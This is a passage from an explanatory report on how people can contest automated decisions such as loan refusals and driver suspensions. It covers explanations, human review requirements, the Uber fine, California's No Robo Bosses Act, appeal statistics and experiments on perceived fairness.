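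There are other reasons for caution. Stewart coded every case alone. One table lists 11 finished cases without access, while another lists 13. The text describes the disputes involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as failing despite access to evidence, but the case list marks all three as having no access. The list also includes disputes about hidden delivery fees and drivers' wages, which have little to do with challenging an automated decision. A few coding errors couldn't explain so wide a gap, but the finding that explanations don't help without evidence is based on only a handful of cases.

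Stewart's better argument is that a right to test the system would give people evidence to show the company before they sue. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, which settled in 2024 for $2.275 million, a tenant with a housing voucher had to sue over a screening score before getting evidence about the algorithm. Few people will do that over one refused flat or loan.

### Gaming, trade secrets and cost

Companies worry that people who can query a model will learn to game it. If applicants discover that the lender stops adding points after 24 months in a job, some may stay in their jobs until then, which is legitimate. Others may lie, but a lender that checks payslips can catch them. Huang and Grote raise another concern, that privileged people are better able to change their circumstances to suit a model, so openness could increase inequality.

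Stewart calculates that 50 queries would explore less than 1% of the possibilities in a system with 10 to 50 inputs. That may protect a complicated model, but not a simple one. Someone who received exact scores and guessed the form of this lender's three rules could work them out in fewer than ten queries. A lender with trade secrets to protect could answer only "approved" or "refused", which would reveal much less but still have exposed the error about the 8 months. For fraud detection, where some people asking are trying to evade the system, Stewart would allow access only through licensed representatives.

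The company could also cheat by recognising test queries and answering them with a fairer model, as carmakers have programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators. Kroll and colleagues' cryptographic proofs would also help, since they could show that the same model made the decision and answered the test queries.

The cost of supporting a challenge depends on the kind of evidence. Showing people their files and rerunning the model on a corrected file is cheap. Stewart estimates that a testing system would cost less than 10% of what deployment costs, but bases this on what companies spend on credit disputes and data requests, not on a system that anyone has built. Measuring multiplicity requires training many models that all meet the same standards of fairness, though the lender could use one set of models for all its customers.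 Case workers and individual negotiations would probably cost the most, because each case takes up someone's time. Freiesleben and colleagues say that an organisation that can't afford to support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

### Whether people can use the evidence

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. Each received a fictional letter from their city warning that an AI system had helped it find that their home was an illegal holiday rental. They also saw a feature attribution, including "Street code +3.87" and "Anonymous reporter yes/no +2.5".

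The attribution didn't give people what they needed. They wanted to know what they had done wrong, and one demanded a concrete reason, adding, "Don't give me these numbers." The people who saw how to use the attribution in a challenge mostly knew a lot about AI and had worked on its fairness. Those who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they couldn't see how knowing this would help their case.

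The participants were reacting to an imaginary accusation, and many had backgrounds in computing, engineering or law. Most people refused a loan would probably find the numbers even less useful. A what-if form might be easier, since a person could enter her own details and see a different answer without knowing statistics, but the interviews didn't test one. Stewart suggests that the system run a standard set of queries on request and report the results in plain language, so that people don't have to think of their own.

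Many participants wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, much like Huang and Grote's case worker. Participants broadly agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes wasn't their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time they would spend doing it. One would have preferred city employees to contest the AI's output before sending the letter.

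## What counts as human review, and how often it corrects errors

City employees who check an AI's finding before a letter goes out do a different job from employees who hear an appeal after it arrives. People who call for "a human decision" may want either, or may want to keep the AI out altogether. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, separates three rights:

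- **Appeal:** software makes the decision, and the decision subject can take it to a person who has the final say.
- **Opt-out:** she can ask for a human decision-maker instead of the software.
- **Exclusion:** software may not make certain kinds of decision, whether or not anyone objects.

According to the paper, the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United States and others have endorsed a right to a human decision, though the public has paid little attention.

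If the loan applicant can appeal, she sends her payslip after the refusal, and an officer can change the 8 months to 18. If she opts out, an officer assesses her from the start, but she has to choose before she knows the model's result, and the officer may read the same false entry. Excluding models from lending would prevent the 0.46, but it would also hurt customers who do better with the model than with an officer.

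The GDPR's right to contest a decision is a right to appeal. California's privacy rules let people opt out, though a company can offer an appeal instead. A third approach, excluding automation from certain decisions, is the oldest of the three in European law. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, traces it to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automatically produced profile of their personality. Huq found no sign that anyone had ever applied the law to machine learning.

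### For and against a human decision

The argument for excluding AI from decisions is strongest where the law already requires a fair procedure. Americans have a right to understand the reasons for certain major decisions and to contest them openly. *Position*, a machine-learning paper about due process, argues that current AI can't guarantee this right and so shouldn't make those decisions.

Huq considers and rejects four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision by the state: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the way machines reason about individuals, and the effects on society. On accuracy, Huq mentions Flint, Michigan, which had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from residents and went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes far less often. On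 social effects, Huq shares the worry that machine learning gives more power to already powerful organisations, but doubts that individuals could correct this by exercising a right one at a time.

Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that has sound training data, performs to industry standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further, proposing a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people.

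These objections count mainly against opt-outs and exclusion, because both replace the machine's decision with a person's. An appeal keeps the model and has a person review the disputed cases, so it lowers accuracy only if reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. A right to a well-calibrated model also wouldn't have helped the loan applicant, whose lender may have had an excellent model and one incorrect record. Huq does accept excluding machines from decisions that involve an ethical judgement, and from those where there is no sound outcome to predict, which critics say is the problem with software that rates teachers.

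All three rights depend on being able to tell a human decision from a machine's. *The right to human decision* warns that this distinction isn't always clear, and that mixed teams of people and AI will make it harder to draw.

### What a reviewer needs

The EU's data protection authorities, like Spain's, require a reviewer to have authority, competence and all the relevant data, which on an appeal includes anything new that the decision subject sends in. Their 2018 guidelines don't say how long a review should take, but a reviewer without time can't use any of these. So there are four conditions:

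- **Authority:** she can change the decision without risking her job or her bonus.
- **Competence:** she understands this kind of decision and knows how the system tends to go wrong.
- **Information:** she sees the file, the evidence behind it and the person's own account.
- **Time:** she has long enough to compare them.

Mike (2026) adds in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that a review is only rubber-stamping if the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the system's output.

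Suppose the lender's reviewer sees only the score of 0.46. Even with complete authority, twenty years of experience and plenty of time, she can't find the false entry. She can only confirm the refusal or reverse it on a hunch. If she approves everyone who scores above 0.45, she has only lowered the pass mark. Showing her the file doesn't help much, because "8 months" looks normal until she sees a payslip that contradicts it. Usually only the applicant can supply that payslip, which is a good reason to hear from the applicant before anyone decides.

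Human review can fail for lack of time even when the other conditions are met. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a system to reject claims in bulk, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figure is right, the doctors could not have read the medical files, so their training and authority made no difference.

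When these conditions fail, people merely rubber-stamp an otherwise automatic process. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) cites Ben Wagner, who calls this "quasi-automation", and Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls the person in that position a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs a crash, the nearest employee takes the blame when the whole system fails.

### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

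In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether people at Uber had really taken part in closing drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that a specialist team in Kraków made the decisions. The court held that Uber hadn't shown that the team's role was much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before deciding, and Uber hadn't explained the employees' qualifications or knowledge. Of the four conditions, the court doubted that the reviewers met those on information and competence.

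A driver can't know what happens in an office in Kraków, so the court also expected Uber to show what its employees had done. A company that keeps no record of its reviews will find that difficult, even if the reviews were thorough.

A companion case concerned Ola, a rival app that estimated how likely each driver was to commit fraud and kept an earnings profile that affected who got which rides. The court treated these as automated decisions too, though they didn't close anyone's account. Drawing on these and other European cases, Mike argues that a flag or ranking is serious enough to count if it lowers a worker's standing and so affects later opportunities, but that missing out on a single job is not.

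### The €825 million fine

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions also concerned Uber's accounts. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026.

The case began in 2020, when a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to CNIL, the French regulator, on behalf of Uber drivers. There were 171 of them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and CNIL worked with it on the case. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

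The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud. It also deactivated the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. CNIL refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked, so the effect on them was significant. The authority concluded that Uber had broken the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board.

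Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected frauds included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of the drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income." The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

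Uber strongly disagrees and has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. It told Sterling that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without a human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, saying that 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated for low ratings in 2021.

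Part of this disagreement is about facts. Uber's records should show whether anyone there looked at the drivers with low ratings before the company permanently closed their accounts.

A driver who can dispute a suspension has a right to appeal, but he loses income before he can use it. Under the GDPR, that right is a safeguard for automated decisions that the law otherwise allows, and it can't make a prohibited decision lawful. Uber's suspensions could therefore have been illegal even if its dispute process was excellent. Uber has a better defence in saying that the suspensions were brief, because a short suspension may not affect a driver significantly. Mike argues, however, that automated steps can count together if their combined effect on someone's livelihood is large enough. That would cover a driver whom the software suspends for a day or two every month.

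The figure of 126 covers only one year and excludes everyone suspended for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many people were affected in total. The regulators' announcements don't include how many drivers the software suspended, how many of them complained, or how many got their accounts back, so outsiders can't tell from them whether Uber's human reviewers corrected many mistakes.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

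California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) will require human review before a decision is made. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it the first such law in the country (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026).

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the result. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. An employee who is disciplined or fired on the basis of a confirmed result gets written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person confirmed the result. The notice also names someone to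 contact, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

The Act requires a check but grants no appeal, because the employer doesn't have to reconsider. The employee learns what data the system used only after she has lost her job.

The reviewer can corroborate the result with personnel files, witness interviews or samples of the employee's work, but she can also use the data that produced it, so the check may be weak. Suppose a warehouse system records 40 idle minutes for a worker whose scanner was broken. If the reviewer sees the 40 minutes in the log and confirms the warning, she has arguably done what the Act requires, although she has only reread the system's own record. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation", but the final text does not. In such an investigation,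 the reviewer might well have asked the worker about the scanner.

SmarterArticles points out that the power to override software is not new. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and terminations at a Baltimore warehouse without input from supervisors. Amazon replied that supervisors could override it. About 300 full-time employees there lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. That figure does not show how often supervisors intervened, which would be a much better indication of the quality of the review than their power to do so.

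The Act usefully follows the Amsterdam court on the burden of proof. Once somebody has shown that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But the penalty is only $500 per violation, and enforcement is up to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a right for workers to sue for damages, changed "worker" to "employee", and dropped the deactivation of accounts from the main duties. Californian Uber drivers, whom state law generally treats as independent contractors, will therefore probably get nothing from the Act.

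### How well people correct algorithms

All these rules assume that a person who reviews a decision properly will notice mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world and found little evidence for this assumption. Twenty of the documents, all passed or proposed legislation, restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. The rest set a higher standard, such as real discretion or meaningful human input.

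Green criticizes policies that require officials to oversee algorithms, because most research suggests that people can't do this reliably. Green also argues that the policies make matters worse, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who supervises it, and that official gets the blame when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify in writing why they need an algorithm, show evidence that people can oversee it, and get public approval before using it.

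Green is writing about the judgement people make when an algorithm produces its result, as when a judge reads a risk score before deciding on bail. Someone who hears an appeal also has a complaint to consider, and often new evidence. Green's criticism therefore applies more strongly to a clerk who signs every refusal than to an officer who reviews an appeal with new evidence, such as a payslip.

An experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), *Putting a human in the loop*, shows what can happen without new evidence. They asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Each pupil's profile listed nine facts, such as favourite subject and family background. Participants chose whether to take predictions from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to accept the predictions,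 while the other could change them.

People who could not adjust the model's predictions chose to use the model 66% of the time. Being able to adjust them raised this by 7 percentage points and made people more confident in their answers. But the answers were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles for people who could adjust the predictions and 17.4 for those who could not.

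Participants in Sele and Chugunova's study changed 63% of the predictions, so they weren't rubber-stamping them. But they adjusted only 60% of the predictions that were off by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. When they did adjust the worse predictions, they made smaller changes. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake".

The participants had an almost impossible task, though, because they saw only the same nine facts as the model. They had no way to tell when a pupil had done far better than those facts suggested. Most participants were also students with no experience of the job, and the loss of accuracy was small. The experiment is good evidence that reviewing the same information again adds little, but it doesn't test reviewers who have new information.

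When reviewers see the AI's assessment may also matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran two simulated experiments in which people judged defendants and saw an AI's assessment either before or after making up their own minds. Wrong advice affected their judgement, particularly when it came first. A lender could easily apply this by hiding the score until the reviewer has written down her own view of the file.

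*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines American judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on bail. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it in accuracy and fairness. Those judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

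De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. The call workers didn't know which scores were wrong, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could also judge the risk from their conversation with the caller and the family's records.

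Unlike the Swiss participants, the call workers and the best judges had information that the software lacked. This suggests that appeals, if people file them, should catch more errors than routine checks do, because the person affected by the decision can bring her own evidence.

### How a high reversal rate can leave most errors standing

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, and 200 of these refusals are wrong. 15% of the wrongly refused people appeal (30 people), as do 5% of the other 800 (40 people). Reviewers correct 80% of the wrong refusals that reach them and reverse only 10% of the sound ones.

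They therefore correct 24 errors and wrongly reverse 4 sound refusals. The lender can report that 28 of its 70 appeals succeeded, or 40%. A critic may take this to mean that 40% of all refusals are wrong, when the true figure is 20%. The lender may take it to mean that its appeals process works, when the process has corrected only 24 of the 200 errors, or 12%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

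| What changes | Cases reviewed | Reversals | Errors corrected, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 28 (40%) | 24 (12%) |
| Reviewers reverse 40% of cases at random | 70 | 28 (40%) | 12 (6%) |
| Reviewers never make a mistake | 70 | 30 (43%) | 30 (15%) |
| Twice as many of the wrongly refused appeal | 100 | 52 (52%) | 48 (24%) |
| A person reviews every refusal | 1,000 | 240 (24%) | 160 (80%) |

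Reviewers who decide at random get the same reversal rate as competent ones, so the rate doesn't measure reviewers' competence. Perfect reviewers would correct only six more errors than ordinary ones, because the other 170 wrongly refused people never appeal. Getting more of them to appeal would correct many more errors than training reviewers. Reviewing every refusal corrects by far the most errors but has the lowest reversal rate. It also requires 1,000 reviews instead of 70 and wrongly reverses 80 sound refusals, which a lender may regard as too expensive.

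### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The real figures look like an extreme version of this example. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide public health cover to older and disabled Americans, often require approval before a treatment. KFF, a health policy organisation, counted about 4.1 million full or partial refusals in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.5% of them, and the plans overturned about 81% of the refusals they reconsidered. So the plans overturned just over 9% of all refusals.

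Some of the other refusals were surely wrong as well, but perhaps not most of them, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A refusal that was reversed may also have been reasonable at the time, if the doctor had left out a document and sent it with the appeal. A count of reversals can't distinguish this from a case like the loan applicant's, where the payslip would also lead to a reversal but the original decision was a mistake.

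Plans report how many requests they refuse, but the published totals don't separate the refusals that software made or influenced from those that a person made alone. An 81% reversal rate is therefore evidence about the insurers, but not specifically about their algorithms.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, shows how easily people can confuse the two. The families who sued in 2023 alleged that nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care, had an error rate of over 90%, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes decisions about cover. The families also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, the 90% comes from the cases of about one policyholder in 500 and is very weak evidence of the error rate for the rest.

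Medicare has one rule that other systems could copy. If a patient appeals a plan's refusal and the plan upholds it, the plan must send the case to an independent reviewer without the patient asking. Patients still have to file the first appeal, but they don't have to file a second.

### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users both an explanation and a review. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user which facts and rule it relied on, and whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which can't be made by automated means alone. If the user is still unhappy, she can go to an independent dispute body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

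The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had since 2024 challenged about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms had reversed about 30% of them. That is nearly 50 million reversals, far more than any court could have handled. But platforms make billions of these decisions each year, and users don't challenge the vast majority.

It is unclear how much human attention each complaint gets. Spending one minute on each would take about 1,700 years of full-time work, which the largest companies could afford. But the Act requires only that staff supervise the decisions. A platform might let software sort the complaints, have an employee approve the results in batches, and argue that this isn't solely automated. This wouldn't meet the four conditions for a meaningful review, because the employee would have neither the information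 nor the time to disagree.

Platforms must declare whether each original decision was automated, which American insurers don't disclose. But the Commission's total for reversals combines automated and human decisions, so it doesn't show whether people overturn automated removals more often than human ones.

Huq thinks individuals may be too erratic a safeguard against bad automated decisions, and suggests frequent audits as one alternative. A lender could also use an audit to estimate how many people were wrongly refused but never appealed, which it can't learn from appeals. In the invented example, 930 people never appeal, and 170 of them were wrongly refused. If the lender picked 100 of their files at random and checked them against payslips and other outside evidence, it would expect to find about 18 wrong refusals, and could then estimate the total among all 930.

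## How people judged by algorithms rate explanations and appeals

Perceived fairness is whether people think a decision-maker treated them fairly. An audit can show how many people a lender wrongly refused, but it doesn't measure perceived fairness. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements about a decision. Informational fairness is whether people think the decision-maker gave enough clear information. Procedural fairness is whether they think the process was fair, for example because it was consistent and gave them a say and a chance to correct mistakes.

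A decision can seem fair without being accurate or just. The loan applicant might consider a polite refusal fair and never learn that her file said 8 months instead of 18, while someone else might resent a correct refusal. Governments still have a practical reason to care about perceived fairness, because people are more willing to obey and cooperate with authorities whose procedures seem fair.

### Explanation, oversight and appeal in one experiment

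Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested both remedies together. They asked 267 people to read about Kim, who applied online for a bank loan and got a refusal a few hours later. Each person read one of 24 versions of the story, which differed in four ways:

- **Explanation:** Some people learned how much each piece of information had counted and what would have got Kim the loan. Others learned only what information the bank had asked for.
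- **Oversight:** Either the process was fully automated, or a bank employee checked the algorithm's decision when its confidence was low.
- **Appeal:** Kim either had no way to contest the refusal, could object and send more information to the same system, or could ask a new person to decide again from the original information.
- **Stakes:** Kim wanted the money for a house or for a holiday.

Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness and accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The right to contest raised ratings of procedural fairness, and the corresponding figure was 14%. The researchers found no effect of oversight or the stakes on either rating.

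Participants also rated how fair the process was overall. Each extra point of procedural fairness was associated with 0.87 more points of overall fairness, compared with only 0.27 for informational fairness. So a bank that wanted people to think well of it but could offer only one remedy should probably offer the appeal.

But the questionnaire was weighted towards appeals. One of its seven statements about procedural fairness concerned whether the decision could be corrected, and the right to contest affected answers to that statement far more than answers to the others. People also doubted that an appeal gave Kim much chance to express a view. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated that chance at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to object and −0.65 with a new decision-maker.

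The right to contest a decision raised ratings of procedural fairness by about the same amount with or without an explanation, and the data favoured "no interaction" by about 13 to 1. You might expect people to value an appeal more when it comes with an explanation, since the CJEU treats an explanation as a means of contesting a decision. The study may not have found this because nobody had to write Kim's appeal, and a person who has to fill in the form will quickly notice if she doesn't know what to object to.

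People also rated the two kinds of appeal about equally, although only the first would let the loan applicant send her payslip. But an earlier study by Lyons and colleagues, which Yurrita and colleagues discuss, found that people thought the appeal with new information was fairest. Its participants could compare several kinds of appeal, while Yurrita's saw only one. When Lyons's participants had to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who did it.

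### Who has the final say

Two years later, some of the same researchers found that human involvement did make a difference. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI alone decides whether the owner gets a warning letter. In the other, the AI flags the address, then a civil servant evaluates the result and decides whether to send the letter.

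People rated the decision-maker higher on ability, benevolence and integrity when a civil servant was involved. They also rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of the city's benevolence were negative in both cases, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, on a scale from −3 to 3.

The researchers also varied whether the AI applied fixed rules or calculated a probability. In their earlier interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes, 20 had judged a decision-maker's integrity partly by this, and many wanted to know which rule they had broken. But in the larger study, the type of model had no clear effect on ratings of integrity. This gives some reason to doubt that switching to an interpretable model will by itself reassure the public.

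Yurrita and colleagues suggest that human involvement mattered this time because the civil servant made every final decision. The bank employee in the 2023 study stepped in only when the algorithm was unsure, so Kim's refusal might never have reached a person. The researchers also asked about the decision-maker's qualities before asking about fairness, which may have made people think harder about who was deciding.

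Larger studies let us compare more degrees of involvement. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans about police searches, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Participants rated one of four procedures from 1 to 7, without knowing how any case turned out:

| Who decides | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| A person who always does their own analysis as well as seeing the algorithm's | 5.20 |
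| A person without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| A person who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 |
| The algorithm, with no possibility of overriding it | 4.64 |

The two middle scores are not significantly different, so people rated an official who mostly follows the algorithm about as highly as one who does all the work. The official who mostly follows the algorithm scored only 0.20 points above full automation, a difference that a study of 267 people would usually fail to detect. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence that light oversight has no effect, though it suggests that any effect is small.

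*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, who thought an algorithm that decided sentencing, bail or arbitration cases was less fair than a human judge. Overall, this gap disappeared when a human judge consulted the algorithm but kept the final say, even if the judge barely scrutinised its recommendation. It closed completely among White and conservative participants but only narrowed among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people rated decisions made by a human and an AI together much like those made by a human alone.

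The studies differ on how much the human reviewer's effort matters. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated a thorough official 0.36 points higher than one who usually followed the algorithm, while Chen and colleagues found that people's ratings did not depend on how intensively the judge reviewed the recommendation. Both studies suggest that giving a person the final say improves ratings even if that person does little. Chen and colleagues warn that this could lead to "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. A hurried reviewer who sees only the score will correct few errors but might still improve the public's opinion of the system.

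### Reasons from people and machines

Institutions can also close much of this gap by giving better reasons. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany three letters from public authorities, about an asylum seeker's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Each letter gave one of five kinds of reasons and either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

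In the daycare case, one group read only that the city couldn't offer the child a place. A second group read an empty reason, that the city allocates places under the "applicable regulations". A third read an abstract rule about capacity, distance and the desired starting date. A fourth read this rule and a causal reason specific to the case, that the chosen centres had no free places. A fifth read the rule and a counterfactual reason, that the mother could have got an offer if she had considered centres further away.

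Henning and Langenbach averaged people's ratings of the outcome and of how the authority had treated the applicant, both from 1 to 7. The table uses their statistical estimates to compare each letter with a human decision that gave no reasons:

| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| Empty | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| Abstract rule | +0.34 | −0.10 |
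| Causal | +0.82 | +0.64 |
| Counterfactual | +0.74 | +0.53 |

Specific reasons helped automated decisions more than human ones, reducing the gap between them from 0.58 points to about 0.2. An automated decision with specific reasons scored well above a human decision with none. The gap remained statistically significant in the daycare case but not in the refugee and university cases.

Causal and counterfactual reasons scored about equally well overall. In the daycare case, people preferred the causal reason, perhaps because the counterfactual one sounds like blaming the mother for wanting a centre near home. Participants could not check whether the reasons were true, so a false but specific reason would presumably have scored just as well.

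American experiments on how people view human and AI judges found smaller benefits from understandable decisions. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked participants to rate the fairness of a case that a man loses before a human or an AI judge. In the first experiment, 1,710 people read about a refund for a damaged camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a sentence for manslaughter. Replacing the human with an AI lowered the fairness rating by 0.47 points on a 7-point scale. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and an understandable decision by 0.31. A second experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail case, found almost the same benefits, 0.29 for a hearing and 0.30 for an understandable decision.

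Chen and colleagues conclude that institutions could offset the unpopularity of AI judges by giving people a hearing or a clearer decision than a human court would have given them. In the first experiment, either improvement alone was nearly enough. An AI judge that held a hearing scored about 0.17 points below a human judge who didn't, and an AI decision that was easy to understand scored about 0.16 points below a human decision that was hard to understand. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

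This experiment mainly tested how people react to being told that a decision can be explained. People in the "interpretable" group read that the judge had used a flowchart and that anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered, but they didn't see the flowchart. Participants didn't speak to the AI judge either. They read that John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and that the algorithm could evaluate his credibility and emotions. People might be much less impressed by a real hearing before software.

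### Why people want a human reviewer

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap between human and AI judges than beliefs about whether the person being judged had a voice or was understood, so people might come to accept AI judges if they see good evidence that the judges are accurate. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results support this only partly. Perceived accuracy helped to explain why people liked an official who always did their own analysis, but it didn't explain why they disliked full automation.

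People may also prefer human review because a human reviewer seems easier to influence than an algorithm. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed this in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggesting that people want control over the process because it improves their chance of a favourable result. In an online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. Participants valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure they were understood.

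A preference for human review is harder to interpret when people think they can influence the reviewer. One loan applicant might do so by sending a payslip, which the reviewer should be open to considering. Another might do so by being charming, persistent or good at writing letters, which would put people with less education or time at a disadvantage. Both applicants would tell a researcher that they prefer a human. If they prefer one because they think they can win, their preference isn't evidence that humans decide more accurately.

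Some of Kim's judges wanted this flexibility too. In their written answers, 47 of the 267 wanted Kim to be able to discuss the case with a person, and some hoped for compassion. But 44 discussed the pros and cons of a standard process that treats everyone equally, and 39 thought an algorithm would help remove human bias. A reviewer who makes an exception for Kim treats Kim differently from other applicants, so an institution can't fully provide both flexibility and equal treatment.

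### When people prefer the algorithm

In other studies people rate the algorithm as fairer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach summarise several:

- Marcinkowski and colleagues found that students thought an algorithm would handle university admissions more fairly, and with less bias, than a human committee.
- Miller and Keiser found that Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had too few Black officers.
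- Nagtegaal found that public employees rated algorithms as fairer for simple tasks and people as fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify.
- Araujo and colleagues found similar ratings for people and algorithms in general, but higher ratings for algorithms when the consequences were severe.

A plausible explanation for the first three results is that people compare the algorithm with the particular human they expect to get. A camera looks good compared with an officer who might be prejudiced, and it only has to record whether a car crossed a line. Someone who imagines a sympathetic and experienced official will prefer the human. People's answers when asked whether they prefer "a human" therefore depend largely on which human they imagine, which the question doesn't specify.

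The result on severe consequences is harder to explain, since people preferred human judges in the bail and manslaughter cases. The results on university admissions also conflict. Henning and Langenbach's participants rated an official about half a point fairer than a machine when neither gave reasons. They were a cross-section of German adults reading about one rejected applicant, whereas Marcinkowski's were students, who may have had their own views of admissions committees. This could explain the conflicting results, but nobody has tested it.

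### What Kim's judges didn't have to lose

Most of these experiments asked people to judge what happened to somebody else. Yurrita and colleagues told Kim's story in the third person because people tend to call a process fair when it gives them what they want. This made the comparison between procedures cleaner, but it also removed the disappointment of being refused a loan. Participants agreed that a house loan mattered more than a holiday loan, yet this hardly affected their fairness ratings. It might have affected them more if the participants had stood to lose a house themselves.

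A story also gives people facts that a decision subject can't usually see. Participants in the holiday-rental study were told that the civil servant evaluated the AI's output and used their own judgement. A real appeal also takes time and effort, so people may think better of a bank that offers one and still not use it.

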